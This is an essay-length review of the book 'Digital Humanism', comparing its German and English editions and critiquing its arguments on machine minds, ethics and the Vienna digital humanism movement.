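# "Digital Humanism" by Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld: the English edition of 2022

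## The book and what changed between German and English

*Digital Humanism* (2022), by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld, is a short book on the philosophy and culture of artificial intelligence. They argue that computers simulate thought, feeling and judgement without having them, and that digital technology should remain a tool for human aims. They call this position digital humanism and develop it largely through science-fiction films. The Munich trade publisher Piper published the German original, *Digitaler Humanismus*, in 2018. The academic publisher Springer released the English translation as an open-access book in September 2022, after a gap of four years, which is long for a book on this subject.

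Nida-Rümelin studied philosophy and physics and taught philosophy and political theory at the University of Munich. In 2001 and 2002 he was state minister for culture in Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens. By the time of the English edition he was vice president of the German Ethics Council, which advises government and parliament, and sat on the board of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). Weidenfeld, who is married to him, has a doctorate in American cultural studies, writes novels and non-fiction, and teaches film studies and creative writing. In the preface they say that Nida-Rümelin had used the phrase "digital humanism" in talks for years before they decided to write a book about it. The philosophy is recognisably his, and the footnotes cite his other books on utilitarianism, other minds and what it means to act for reasons.

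### From film scene to argument

Most chapters follow one pattern. The authors retell a scene, name the philosophical idea they find in it, test the idea with arguments, and return to the film to draw a conclusion. Chapter 6, for example, opens near the end of *I, Robot* (2004), where a central computer called VIKI has confined people to their homes, reasoning that humanity would destroy itself if left alone and that some humans must die so that the rest survive. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see utilitarianism here, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. To program it, they explain, one would have to give every possible consequence of an action a numerical value, weight each value by the probability of that consequence, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. They object that doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist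 even if his organs would save several other patients, and that a judge may not convict an innocent person to deter a wave of crimes. A machine that only maximises total welfare would get both cases wrong, so they conclude that VIKI has no grasp of morality at all.

Elsewhere Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld interpret films against their apparent meaning. Steven Spielberg made *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) so that viewers would pity its discarded robots, but the authors take the robots as a metaphor for the treatment of enslaved African Americans. In *Ex Machina* the robot Ava seems to fall in love with the young man who has come to test it, then leaves him locked in a room to die. The authors concede that the film at times suggests Ava has real feelings, but they choose another interpretation. This is fair as long as they use films only to illustrate positions and not as evidence, since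 a screenwriter can give a robot feelings or withhold them as the plot requires. They mostly do so, but they are wrong to treat Ava's indifference to two killings as "a proof" that it has no consciousness, because some human killers, whose consciousness nobody doubts, feel no remorse either.

In the abstract for *Digital Humanism*, the publisher says that every chapter opens with a film scene. Nearly all do, five of them with scenes from *I, Robot*, but chapter 14 opens with a chatbot conversation and chapter 15 with a cartoon about a wedding.

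### Digital humanism and its opponent

The introduction places digital humanism between two camps. "Apocalyptics" expect machines to surpass people and turn against them. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention such warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Euphorics" expect robots to take over human work and leave everyone free. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld respond to the first camp by expressing trust in human reason, and to the second by insisting that digital technology has systematic limits.

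Chapter 5 gives a fuller definition based on authorship, which Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use to mean a person's capacity to weigh reasons, choose goals and answer for the result. They argue that digital technology should expand this capacity, not threaten it, and that nobody should treat the success of computers as a reason to doubt that people have it. This leads to practical demands. Customers should have a right to speak to a human being, companies should label letters written by software, and carmakers should improve safety through assistance systems rather than programs that weigh one life against another.

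*Digital Humanism* argues against what its authors call "Silicon Valley ideology", a label they admit is somewhat simplistic. They trace this ideology to an American Puritan hope of salvation in a pure world, free of sin and dirt. In the digital version, engineers replace God as creators, the perfect being is a self-improving, error-free machine, and paradise consists of transparency, universal connection and the absence of ambiguity. The ideology starts from the humanist wish to improve human life but eventually aims to overcome the human altogether. It then becomes transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their natural limits through technology. The authors cite no founder, company or manifesto in this description, so it works better as a composite portrait than as an account of any particular firm's beliefs.

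### The two editions compared

The German book won the Bruno Kreisky Prize for the best political book of 2018, four years before there was an English edition. The preface to the English edition mentions the prize, and the Renner-Institut, which awards it, names both authors under the main prize for that year in *Bruno-Kreisky-Preis für das politische Buch*, its list of winners since 1993. The Bruno Kreisky Forum, which sits on the jury, has the same entry in its *Bruno-Kreisky-Preis für das Politische Buch* (2024), and describes the prize as one for political writing that stands for values such as freedom, equality, social justice and solidarity. Earlier main prizes went to Amartya Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Charles Taylor. But the Renner-Institut is the political academy of Austria's Social Democrats, and the award is better evidence of the book's political appeal than of the strength of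 its arguments about minds and machines.

| | German original, 2018 | English edition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | *Eine Ethik für das Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("An ethics for the age of artificial intelligence") | *For a Humane Transformation of Democracy, Economy and Culture in the Digital Age* |
| Opening | Two forewords, one by each author | One joint preface |
| Chapters | 20, then an unnumbered conclusion | The same 20 in the same order, then an afterword numbered 21 |
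| Headings of chapters 2 to 20 | A quotation followed by a description | The description alone |
| Illustrations | 16, in black and white | One, by a library catalogue's count |
| Notes | At the end of the book | At the foot of the page, with a list of references |

The German table of contents shows the book's structure, but not how freely individual sentences were reworked. The relative lengths of the chapters suggest that little was cut. Chapter 16, on digital education, is the longest in both editions (14 pages in German, 10 in English), and chapters 10, 12 and 20 are among the shortest in both.

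The English also stays close enough to the German that the original wording is still recognizable. In chapter 9, pedestrians "oversee" red lights, meaning that they overlook them, as in the German verb *übersehen*. In chapter 7's story about an insurance contract that went wrong, a phone call would have fixed the mistake "in analogous times", meaning analogue times, and the insurance company's "employer" is plainly an employee.

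One such choice affects the argument. Chapter 9 is called "Ethical Non-comparability" in English and *Ethische Nicht-Verrechenbarkeit* in German. *Verrechnen* is a bookkeeping term that means to set one item off against another, so the German title refers to a ban on offsetting one person's life or rights against someone else's gain. "Non-comparability" suggests instead that nobody can tell which of two harms is greater. Some sentences in the English chapter come close to saying this, but the authors don't need the claim, and some of their examples assume it is false. In chapter 6, they write that a stranger has no right to share someone's home even if the stranger's gain would far outweigh the owner's loss, which assumes that the gain and the loss can be compared. English readers will follow the argument better if they read "non-comparability" as "no offsetting".

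Quotations in the German chapter headings gave the book a lighter look. Chapter 7 was "Crew entbehrlich" ("crew expendable"), a line on the ship's computer screen in *Alien*, and chapter 10 was "Rette Calvin!" ("Save Calvin!"), a shout from *I, Robot*. The heading of chapter 13 quoted a scam e-mail that Weidenfeld had received, and that of chapter 14 quoted a chatbot's remark about its car. In English, chapter 7 is just "Economic Rationality as a Software Program". Most of the quotations remain inside the chapters, so the change mainly affects the tone. With the pictures gone too, the English edition looks more like a textbook than the trade book it was in German.

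The new subtitle and preface change how the authors pitch the book. In *Digitaler Humanismus*, its programme for the Berlin launch, the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften (2018) presented the German version as a bridge between philosophy and science fiction. The academy described the book as centred on how human thinking, feeling and acting differ from algorithmic processes, and as opposed to a Silicon Valley for which AI threatened to become a substitute religion.

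The English preface starts with world politics. The United States leads a market-driven digitalization built around consumers and marketing, while China leads one that serves the state, controls citizens and stabilizes autocratic power. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld look for a third path and find hints of it in European Union documents on "human-centered AI", but say that nobody yet has a clear-cut idea of what it would be. They offer the book as groundwork for it.

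The English edition is essentially the same book. The chapters on democracy and the economy were there in 2018, so the new subtitle is accurate, but it emphasizes a part of the book that takes up fewer pages than the arguments about minds and morals. The old emphasis remains in the English introduction, which Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld close by offering "a new ethics for the age of Artificial Intelligence", the German subtitle with the word "new" added.

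### New links, old chatbots

Someone went through the notes for the translation, but not completely. The access dates are April 2022 for the web links in the preface and January 2022 for the links to a Spanish short film and a gaming forum in chapter 13, but the link to an interview with Hawking still has its access date of April 2017. For the underlying philosophy, the notes refer English readers to Nida-Rümelin's *A Theory of Practical Reason*, then still forthcoming and dated 2023.

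The book's examples were dated by the time the English edition appeared in 2022. Weidenfeld's conversations with the chatbots Cleverbot and Mitsuku, which fill much of chapter 14, took place in April and October 2017. The most recent system in chapter 11, on why machines can't think, is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also write there that software fails at picture puzzles any child can solve, such as finding the street sign among several images, and in a footnote to chapter 14 that no chatbot has yet deceived a human partner for long. All this was reasonable to write in 2018, but by 2022 it needed at least a comment, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had been producing fluent paragraphs on request for two years. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could reply that their case rests on principle and not on the clumsiness of any one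 program. But they repeatedly use that clumsiness as illustration, and readers who have talked to a better machine will find those pages less persuasive.

### Translator and licence

The copyright page identifies the text as a translation of Piper's German edition but doesn't name a translator, and the library record for *Digital Humanism* lists only the two authors.

The book's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-NoDerivatives 4.0 (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), allows more than ordinary copyright does, but less than "open access" may suggest. Anyone who passes the book on must credit the authors and link to the licence. No one may sell it or use it for profit. People may share the text unchanged, but they need permission to share an adaptation, which includes a translation. A teacher can therefore send the whole book to a class, and a library can keep a copy on its server, but posting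 a Polish translation or publishing a version with an updated chatbot chapter would require permission.

### The paperback of 2023

Springer published the e-book of *Digital Humanism* on 14 September 2022, and booksellers date the print edition one day later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, eleven weeks after the e-book. The timing was unlucky for a chapter in which a chatbot gives itself away within a few lines.

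In October 2023 Piper published *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What can and may artificial intelligence do?"), an updated and expanded paperback edition of the German book by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld. It has 271 pages, while the endnotes in the original began on page 208, so there is probably a fair amount of new text, although the smaller paperback page accounts for some of the difference. Its subtitle is "a plea for digital humanism", followed by "ChatGPT, Metaverse und die Folgen" ("ChatGPT, the metaverse and the consequences"). The additions are most likely about ChatGPT and the metaverse, and they seem to exist only in German.

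The nearest thing in English is bidt's *How ethically (un)problematic is ChatGPT?*, a summary of a guest article that Nida-Rümelin wrote for the German daily *Die Welt* with Dorothea Winter, a research assistant at the Humanistische Hochschule Berlin. They call chatbots such as ChatGPT "large, highly effective plagiarism machines without source citations". They argue that these systems pick up phrases that occur in certain contexts and reproduce them, mostly with correct syntax but without semantics, meaning nothing by the words. The fluency of the newer chatbots apparently did not change Nida-Rümelin's mind, since chapter 14 contains a similar argument about the bots of 2017, that their sentences lack meaning because no intention lies behind them.

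## Why the book denies that machines think or judge

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject two theses about computers, strong AI and weak AI. They define strong AI as the thesis that human thought and computer processes do not differ in kind. Weak AI is the thesis that software could in principle simulate everything people do when they think, perceive and decide, whether or not the software has a mind.

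The book's definition of weak AI differs from the one readers may know from elsewhere. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) used the term for the much more modest claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they force researchers to state hypotheses precisely. He wrote that he had "no objection" to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* likewise explains Searle's weak AI as the view that computers only simulate thought, which is useful in the way weather simulation is. One can accept these claims and still doubt that software will ever simulate every human ability.

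The authors may not need to refute their stronger version of weak AI, on which software could simulate every human ability. They object in chapter 5 that nobody could then say how human and artificial intelligence differ. But they already give a difference in chapter 3, where they write that digital processes that simulate mental ones are not identical to them, "even if that simulation were perfect". If they are right, weak AI could be true and people would still differ from machines.

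### Simulation and realization

The case against strong AI starts with pain. Behaviourists hold that being in pain is simply behaving in certain ways, such as crying out or pulling one's hand off the stove. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that a patient who keeps still at the dentist's is in pain all the same, and that if behaviour were enough, Apple's voice assistant Siri would have feelings much like ours. They add Thomas Nagel's argument that we could study a bat's brain completely and still not know what it is like to be a bat. They conclude that nobody should confuse simulating a mental state with realizing it, that is, actually having it.

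This argument works against behaviourism, but a defender of machine minds can be a functionalist instead. Functionalists identify pain by the whole role it plays, in a person's inner states as well as in behaviour. The dentist's patient wants the pain to stop and has to make an effort not to flinch, so a functionalist can say that he is in pain, and would say the same of a program whose internal states played all the same roles. Nagel's argument doesn't answer the functionalist, because it is about brains. Studying a bat's brain doesn't tell us what the bat feels, but nobody concludes that bats feel nothing, so the same ignorance about a computer can't show that it feels nothing.

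The best argument in *Digital Humanism* is that we have no evidence for minds in software comparable to the evidence for minds in people and animals. People know their own minds directly and learn to recognise other minds in infancy, and the higher mammals resemble us enough to be credited with minds too. The argument seems right to put the burden of proof on those who claim that software has a mind, but it doesn't show that a digital mind is impossible.

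Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use Searle's Chinese Room as an argument from principle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He eventually does this so well that his answers look just like a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

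According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, paper and stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that the man's head now contains two systems, and that he can report only on the one that speaks English. Searle thought this begged the question, but he also assumed that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system within him can, which is what the critics deny. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that the room as a whole has no intentions or expectations and therefore doesn't understand Chinese, which restates Searle's position without settling the dispute.

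They also adopt a later argument of Searle's, which they call "radical, simple, and true". On this view, a computer is physically a sequence of electrical states, and symbols, grammar and algorithms exist only in people's interpretation of those states. A computer therefore doesn't even manipulate symbols, let alone understand them. I find this hard to reconcile with their claim a few pages earlier that one of the central differences between robots and humans is that robots follow an algorithm and humans don't.

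Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could reply that engineers build computers to fit an algorithm and nobody built the brain that way. But this difference in origin does not show which of the two can think.

Chapter 14 adds the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning, in which a speaker means something by intending the listener to recognise that very intention. Even without an agreed code, someone can warn distant people of a forest fire by interrupting the smoke, as long as those people realise that somebody is doing it on purpose. *Digital Humanism* argues that chatbots have algorithms but no intentions, so their sentences only look like communication.

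One of their own examples is a problem for this argument. A "Bathing prohibited" sign has no intentions either, yet it has meaning for swimmers because an authority put it up. A chatbot's answer about train times could have meaning in the same indirect way, through the company that runs the bot and the conventions of English. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld can accept this and insist that the bot itself means nothing by its words, but that assumes the bot has no intentions, which a believer in strong AI disputes. Grice's theory explains what follows if machines have no minds, but it gives no independent reason to think they have none.

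The remaining argument, in chapter 2, is that nobody treats computers as minds in practice. People scrap their old machines without grief, and nobody applies animal welfare law to robots. Anyone who believed that software was conscious would have to give it rights and stop altering it at will. One obvious objection is that practice can be wrong, as it was for centuries about slaves and animals. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would answer that doubt needs a reason, and that doubting other people's minds would make ordinary life collapse. That is a good answer to someone who doubts human minds, but ordinary life depends much less on the belief that machines have no minds.

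### Gödel's theorem

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue against weak AI using the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns formal systems that contain basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there are arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor refute. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

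Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say this means there are true theorems "which cannot be mathematically proven". That is too strong, since a statement that can't be proved in one formal system may be easy to prove in a richer one. They conclude that no algorithm could represent human thought as a whole, and in the afterword they call the results of Gödel and other logicians a "conclusive refutation" of weak AI.

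The missing steps come from the philosopher John Lucas, whom Nida-Rümelin cites in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, a short restatement of the case. Suppose a machine matches a human mathematician. The statements it can prove are then the theorems of some system F. The machine can't prove G, but the mathematician can see that G is true, so the machine doesn't match the mathematician after all.

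The standard objection is that the mathematician sees only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can prove too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can prove. So people would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning is free of contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his system for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. The objection is especially awkward for Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld because in chapter 5 they describe humanists as people who accept that any of their beliefs could be false.

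Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld might reply that human reasoning isn't a fixed system, because people correct their mistakes, adopt new axioms and argue with one another. A footnote quotes Alan Turing on the need for "an environment of other men". But programs can also take in corrections and new axioms, and Turing wrote that line in a report on how machines might come to behave intelligently. For this reply to work, the authors would need evidence that human revision follows no algorithm, which Gödel's theorem doesn't provide.

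Another footnote in chapter 11 contains a plain error. The authors write that some theorems are easy to prove although no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could produce the proof step by step. But a proof is a finite sequence of statements, and for any finite sequence there is a Turing machine that prints it. No single procedure can decide for every arithmetical statement whether it is true, and no human being can do that either.

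*Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* makes a related mistake in claiming that first-order logic, the basic logic of "all" and "some", doesn't allow algorithmic proof writing. In fact, a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one for every valid formula, though it may run forever on an invalid one.

The same text adds an argument from Karl Popper that if people were as deterministic as Turing machines, one could in principle foresee all future knowledge, and nothing would be genuinely new. But a process can be deterministic without being predictable in advance. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and often the only way to learn what a program will produce is to run it.

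### Sinking cars and self-driving cars

Chapters 6 to 10 are about moral judgment. In them, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. They appeal to non-comparability, which forbids offsetting one person's loss with another's gain. They take the reasoning from the political philosopher John Rawls. I may put up with two hard years of study to get a better job, because I both bear the cost and get the benefit. When one person bears the cost and another gets the benefit, the first is not compensated.

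Their main illustration is the accident that haunts Detective Spooner in *I, Robot*. Two cars are sinking in a river, with Spooner in one and a girl in the other. A robot calculates that he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%. Spooner shouts at it to save the girl, but it saves him, and she dies. In a hundred such accidents, always choosing the person with the better chance would save about 45 people, compared with about 11 for always choosing the other. A robot that maximised expected value would choose the girl only if it counted her life as worth more than four of his. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld side with Spooner, who says that 11% is enough and that a human being would have known it.

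Yet their principle doesn't favour the girl. The robot takes nothing from either of them, and both have the same claim to help. Choosing her because she is young would break the authors' rule against weighing life expectancies. A consequentialist can add that helping the person most likely to be saved doesn't treat anyone's life as worth less. A better reason to save her, which the authors don't use, is that Spooner asked the robot to, and saving him instead went against his decision about his own life. In chapter 8 they say that a request is in itself a reason to act, and in chapter 6 that people may give up their own advantage for others.

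Self-driving cars are a harder case for the consequentialist. Suppose six people step into the road without looking, and the car can only avoid them by seriously injuring its passenger or a pedestrian on the pavement. A car programmed to minimise injuries will swerve if this spares more people from worse harm. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think it unfair to injure someone who did nothing wrong because others were careless, especially as the car itself decides nothing and legislators, manufacturers and programmers have made the choice beforehand. They also warn that if cars steer towards the best-protected vehicle in a crash, people will have a reason to buy less safe ones.

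A consequentialist will answer that before the accident nobody knows who will be in the road and who on the pavement, so everyone has reason to accept a program that lowers everyone's risk. The authors could reply that risks don't fall equally, since a pedestrian who never uses such a car may face new dangers with little benefit. They could add that a right to life means little if it can be overridden whenever that gives a better total outcome. This seems to me the strongest part of their ethics.

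Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's practical advice is weaker. They say that driver-assistance systems can deliver all the safety benefits of digital technology, but they give no figures. If fully automated driving would save more lives, refusing it would also lead to deaths.

Even if consequentialism is wrong, software may still be able to act on a better ethics. A programmer could write down the rule "Brake, and never steer towards a bystander", which respects the authors' principle. Engineers can set limits of this kind and let the program optimise only within them. To show that moral deliberation "can only be done by human beings", the authors need their other premises, that machines have no feelings and that no algorithm can weigh reasons.

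The argument about moral dilemmas in chapter 10 also depends on the claim that machines feel nothing. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp official forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Whatever she does, she fails one of them and feels guilty for the rest of her life. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that computers can't be a model for such reasoning because they deliver unambiguous results. But Sophie also ends up doing one thing, and a program could record that it had left an obligation unmet. The remaining difference is that the program would not feel guilty.

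### Transhumanism and the concession in chapter 20

In chapter 19 Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld criticise the transhumanist wish to escape the human condition altogether, for example by preserving one's brain after death in the hope of waking up in a cloned or mechanical body. Following Sigmund Freud, they call this wish regressive and narcissistic, because being an adult includes accepting that one will die. They do not object to glasses, hearing aids or prosthetic legs, and they welcome robotic limbs for paralysed people.

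A transhumanist can answer that a wish can be good regardless of where it comes from. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld partly concede this when they mention that the old dream of flying looked like a fantasy of omnipotence and led to aircraft. It is also unclear which limits count as human. Vaccines and antibiotics removed dangers that earlier generations had to accept as part of life.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have a better argument in the film *RoboCop*, which they discuss at length. A company implants a chip in an injured policeman so that software controls him in combat while he believes he is making the decisions. The chip destroys his authorship of his own actions, and their humanism rests on such authorship. Authorship gives them a test that doesn't depend on Freud or on what is natural, but enhancements such as a longer life or a better memory might well pass it.

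In Chapter 20, the authors concede that, from an emergentist perspective, one can't rule out software-controlled systems with mental states, even with "the capacity for insight". On this view, higher levels of reality such as minds depend on lower ones without being reducible to them. The authors see no principled argument that only biological material can support feelings and beliefs. But they add that, as things stand, attributing intentions to software would be a mystification.

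This is hard to reconcile with chapter 8, where they say that AI will never be a reliable friend, or with a conclusive refutation based on Gödel. Searle's view would partly resolve the conflict. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and denied only that running a program is enough. On his view, something with the same causal powers as a brain could have a mind. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could say that a future system would have a mind because of what it was made of and how it worked, not because of its software. They would still have to give up the word "never". They could keep the claim that today's machines show no sign of a mind, which their arguments support much better.

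### What AI results since 2022 change

Several of the book's claims about what software can't do now look wrong. Besides the remark about picture puzzles, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write in chapter 11 that translation programs can never be perfect because they don't understand language, and that people are far better than software at reading facial expressions. For the puzzles and for translation, they infer poor performance from a lack of real perception or understanding. This doesn't follow under their own distinction between simulation and realization, since a good enough simulation would perform well without understanding anything. The argument against strong AI doesn't depend on these passages.

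The chatbot test in chapter 14 is the clearest example. On 14 October 2017, Weidenfeld had five minutes to find out whether "Millie" was a person. She asked whether Millie knew the feeling of being tired and ever got bored. Millie dodged the questions and then complained about last night's television, and Weidenfeld correctly decided that Millie was a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, also gave people five minutes, but under stricter conditions, since each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time and then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than the real human. Without the persona, it reached 36%.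 Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56% with the same persona instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%. Questions about human experiences, the kind Weidenfeld had asked, were among the least effective ways to spot the machine, and saying something strange worked better.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers is closer to Weidenfeld's chat because each judge talked to only one partner. Judges in that experiment took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. So the book's remark that people usually soon notice they are talking to a chatbot no longer holds for short conversations with a well-instructed model.

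The 2025 Turing test results don't refute the book's philosophical claim. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Searle's thought experiment starts with a room that already passes, and in a footnote Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny that a chatbot's success in a 2014 Turing test proved anything about its mind. The 2025 judges' choices also don't count against the claim that people refuse to treat computers as minds, since the judges thought they were choosing a person.

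The mathematical results of 2026 bear more directly on weak AI, because Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld chose mathematics as their example of what software can't simulate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. He published no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

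In chapter 11 the authors write that computers calculate quickly but without problem awareness or insight. If insight means whatever it takes to find a deep and new proof, a computer system has now supplied a large part of it. The result also counts against the Popper argument, because running a program produced new knowledge. It does not affect Gödel's theorem, since proving one famous conjecture does not require a system, or a mathematician, to be able to prove every truth.

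Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could point out that a proof can be correct without being understood. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) links to a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, although the Lean code does. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. But this gap in human understanding doesn't show whether Claude understood anything, and the proof doesn't help settle the dispute between Searle and his critics on that question.

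## How the book relates to the Vienna Manifesto and other digital humanisms

In the English preface, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld list other people who use the phrase "digital humanism", among them a group of researchers in Vienna. They write that their book "can be understood as its groundwork". This could mean that the others built on the book, or that it provides the philosophy behind what the others want. The Vienna group's early documents don't support the first reading. The second is more plausible, because Nida-Rümelin went on to co-write the opening chapters of the group's textbook.

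### Earlier uses of the phrase

The phrase "digital humanism" is much older than the book. In *Introduction*, their editorial for a journal issue on digital humanism, Lingua, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trace it to a 1995 article on Marshall McLuhan by the media theorist Arthur Kroker. Kroker used the phrase only in the title and wrote "technological humanism" in the rest of the article.

The historian of religion Milad Doueihi used the term in French to name an idea in his 2011 book *Pour un humanisme numérique*. He describes digital humanism as the result of a convergence between a complex cultural heritage and a technology that has become an unprecedented place of social life. *Milad Doueihi*, a short profile from the Rotterdam art centre Kunstinstituut Melly, credits him with coining the expression, although Kroker had used it in a title 16 years earlier.

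Doueihi describes a digital culture that already exists and compares it to the humanism that grew up in the new cities of the Renaissance, whereas Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld recommend an attitude to technology and warn against false beliefs about machines. One could accept everything Doueihi says about digital culture and still believe in strong AI. The book's reference list includes neither Doueihi nor Kroker, and Lingua and colleagues find no direct link between Doueihi and the later debate in Germany and Austria.

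The consulting firm Gartner used the phrase "digital humanism" in a 2015 report on putting people before technology in business. The phrase had little success, according to NEXT Conference's *What is Digital Humanism?* (2017), which noted that Google Trends didn't recognise it. In 2017, a year before the German book appeared, Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts put on an exhibition about the "dimensions of a new digital humanism".

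### The Manifesto of 2019

In 2018 the City of Vienna commissioned a study for its digital strategy. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020) summarises this study and presents digital humanism as a guiding vision for the city and an alternative to technocratic ideas of digitalisation. On 4 and 5 April 2019 the city's technical university, TU Wien, held the first international workshop on the subject. More than 100 people came from universities, government, business and civil society. They discussed a joint statement at the end of the workshop and finished it online over the following weeks, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*.

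TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) lists 32 authors, starting with the computer scientist Hannes Werthner. Neither Nida-Rümelin nor Weidenfeld is among them. More than a thousand people and organisations have signed it since, but a later signature from Nida-Rümelin or Weidenfeld would show only that they agreed with it, not that their book had shaped it.

Neither the Manifesto nor the workshop summary mentions the book, but this is weak evidence on its own because the Manifesto cites no literature. Better evidence is that Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig of the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) co-wrote both the city's study and the Manifesto, and that the fund names these two texts as the starting point for digital humanism in Vienna.

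Lingua and colleagues nevertheless call Nida-Rümelin the "true catalyst" of serious reflection on digital humanism and put his book before the Manifesto in their history. They show that the book came first, but not that anyone at the workshop used it. In the same journal issue, Erich Prem, a philosopher in the Vienna group, gives a different history in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). He dates the movement's name to May 2019 and lists only Doueihi and the museum exhibition as earlier uses. His date is a little late, given the city's study and the April workshop. He cites two of Nida-Rümelin's later essays but leaves out the 2018 book, so he evidently doesn't regard it as the movement's source. Some of the founders probably knew of the book, given its Austrian prize.

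The Manifesto also draws on a different philosophical tradition. It invokes the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, as a model of critical reasoning across disciplines. But Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld blame "radical positivists" for behaviourism. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, defended a version of behaviourism in the early 1930s.

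### Nida-Rümelin's work with the Vienna group

By 2022 Nida-Rümelin had contributed an essay, *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, to the group's collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, edited by Werthner, Prem, Edward A. Lee and Carlo Ghezzi. He introduces the essay as a central argument from the 2018 book, so he brought the book into the group's literature himself. The essay ends with ideas that are closer to the Manifesto than to Gödel. He writes that digital technology should help to preserve ecosystems for future generations. He also writes that it increases people's responsibility, because it gives them more ways to affect one another, and that they can't hand this responsibility over to an autonomous system.

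Two years later Nida-Rümelin was one of seven editors of the group's textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024). It opens with two chapters he co-wrote, "Humanism and Enlightenment", with Dorothea Winter, and "Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism", with Klaus Staudacher. Students therefore meet his philosophy first, which is the best evidence for the preface's claim. But the editors present the textbook as a successor to the Manifesto and take their definition of digital humanism from it almost word for word. They want a digital humanism that "describes, analyzes, and, most importantly, influences" the interplay of technology and humankind.

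The Manifesto's version of digital humanism has remained the standard one in Vienna. TU Wien still collects signatures for the Manifesto and offers translations. In 2026 the journal *Medienimpulse* reprinted it in German as Werthner's *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus (2019)* and called it a key document in debates about the boundary between humans and machines. Werthner has also written a book called *Digital Humanism*. Lee, the Manifesto's second author, praised the book as a "foundational text" in November 2025 on the page of the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Endorsements of this kind are weak evidence of influence, but they show that the group's members now regard Werthner's book as the foundation.

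### What the book asks of companies and the welfare state

The book's practical demands are easier to compare with the Manifesto than its philosophy is. Most of them come from chapter 7 and the story of an insurance contract. An employee misunderstood a customer and entered the wrong policy in the computer. The company's software concluded a contract the customer had never signed and began to debit his account. When he blocked the payments, it sent him reminders and then legal threats. Everyone he spoke to agreed it was a simple mistake, but this went on for weeks until he reached a person on the phone who stopped it.

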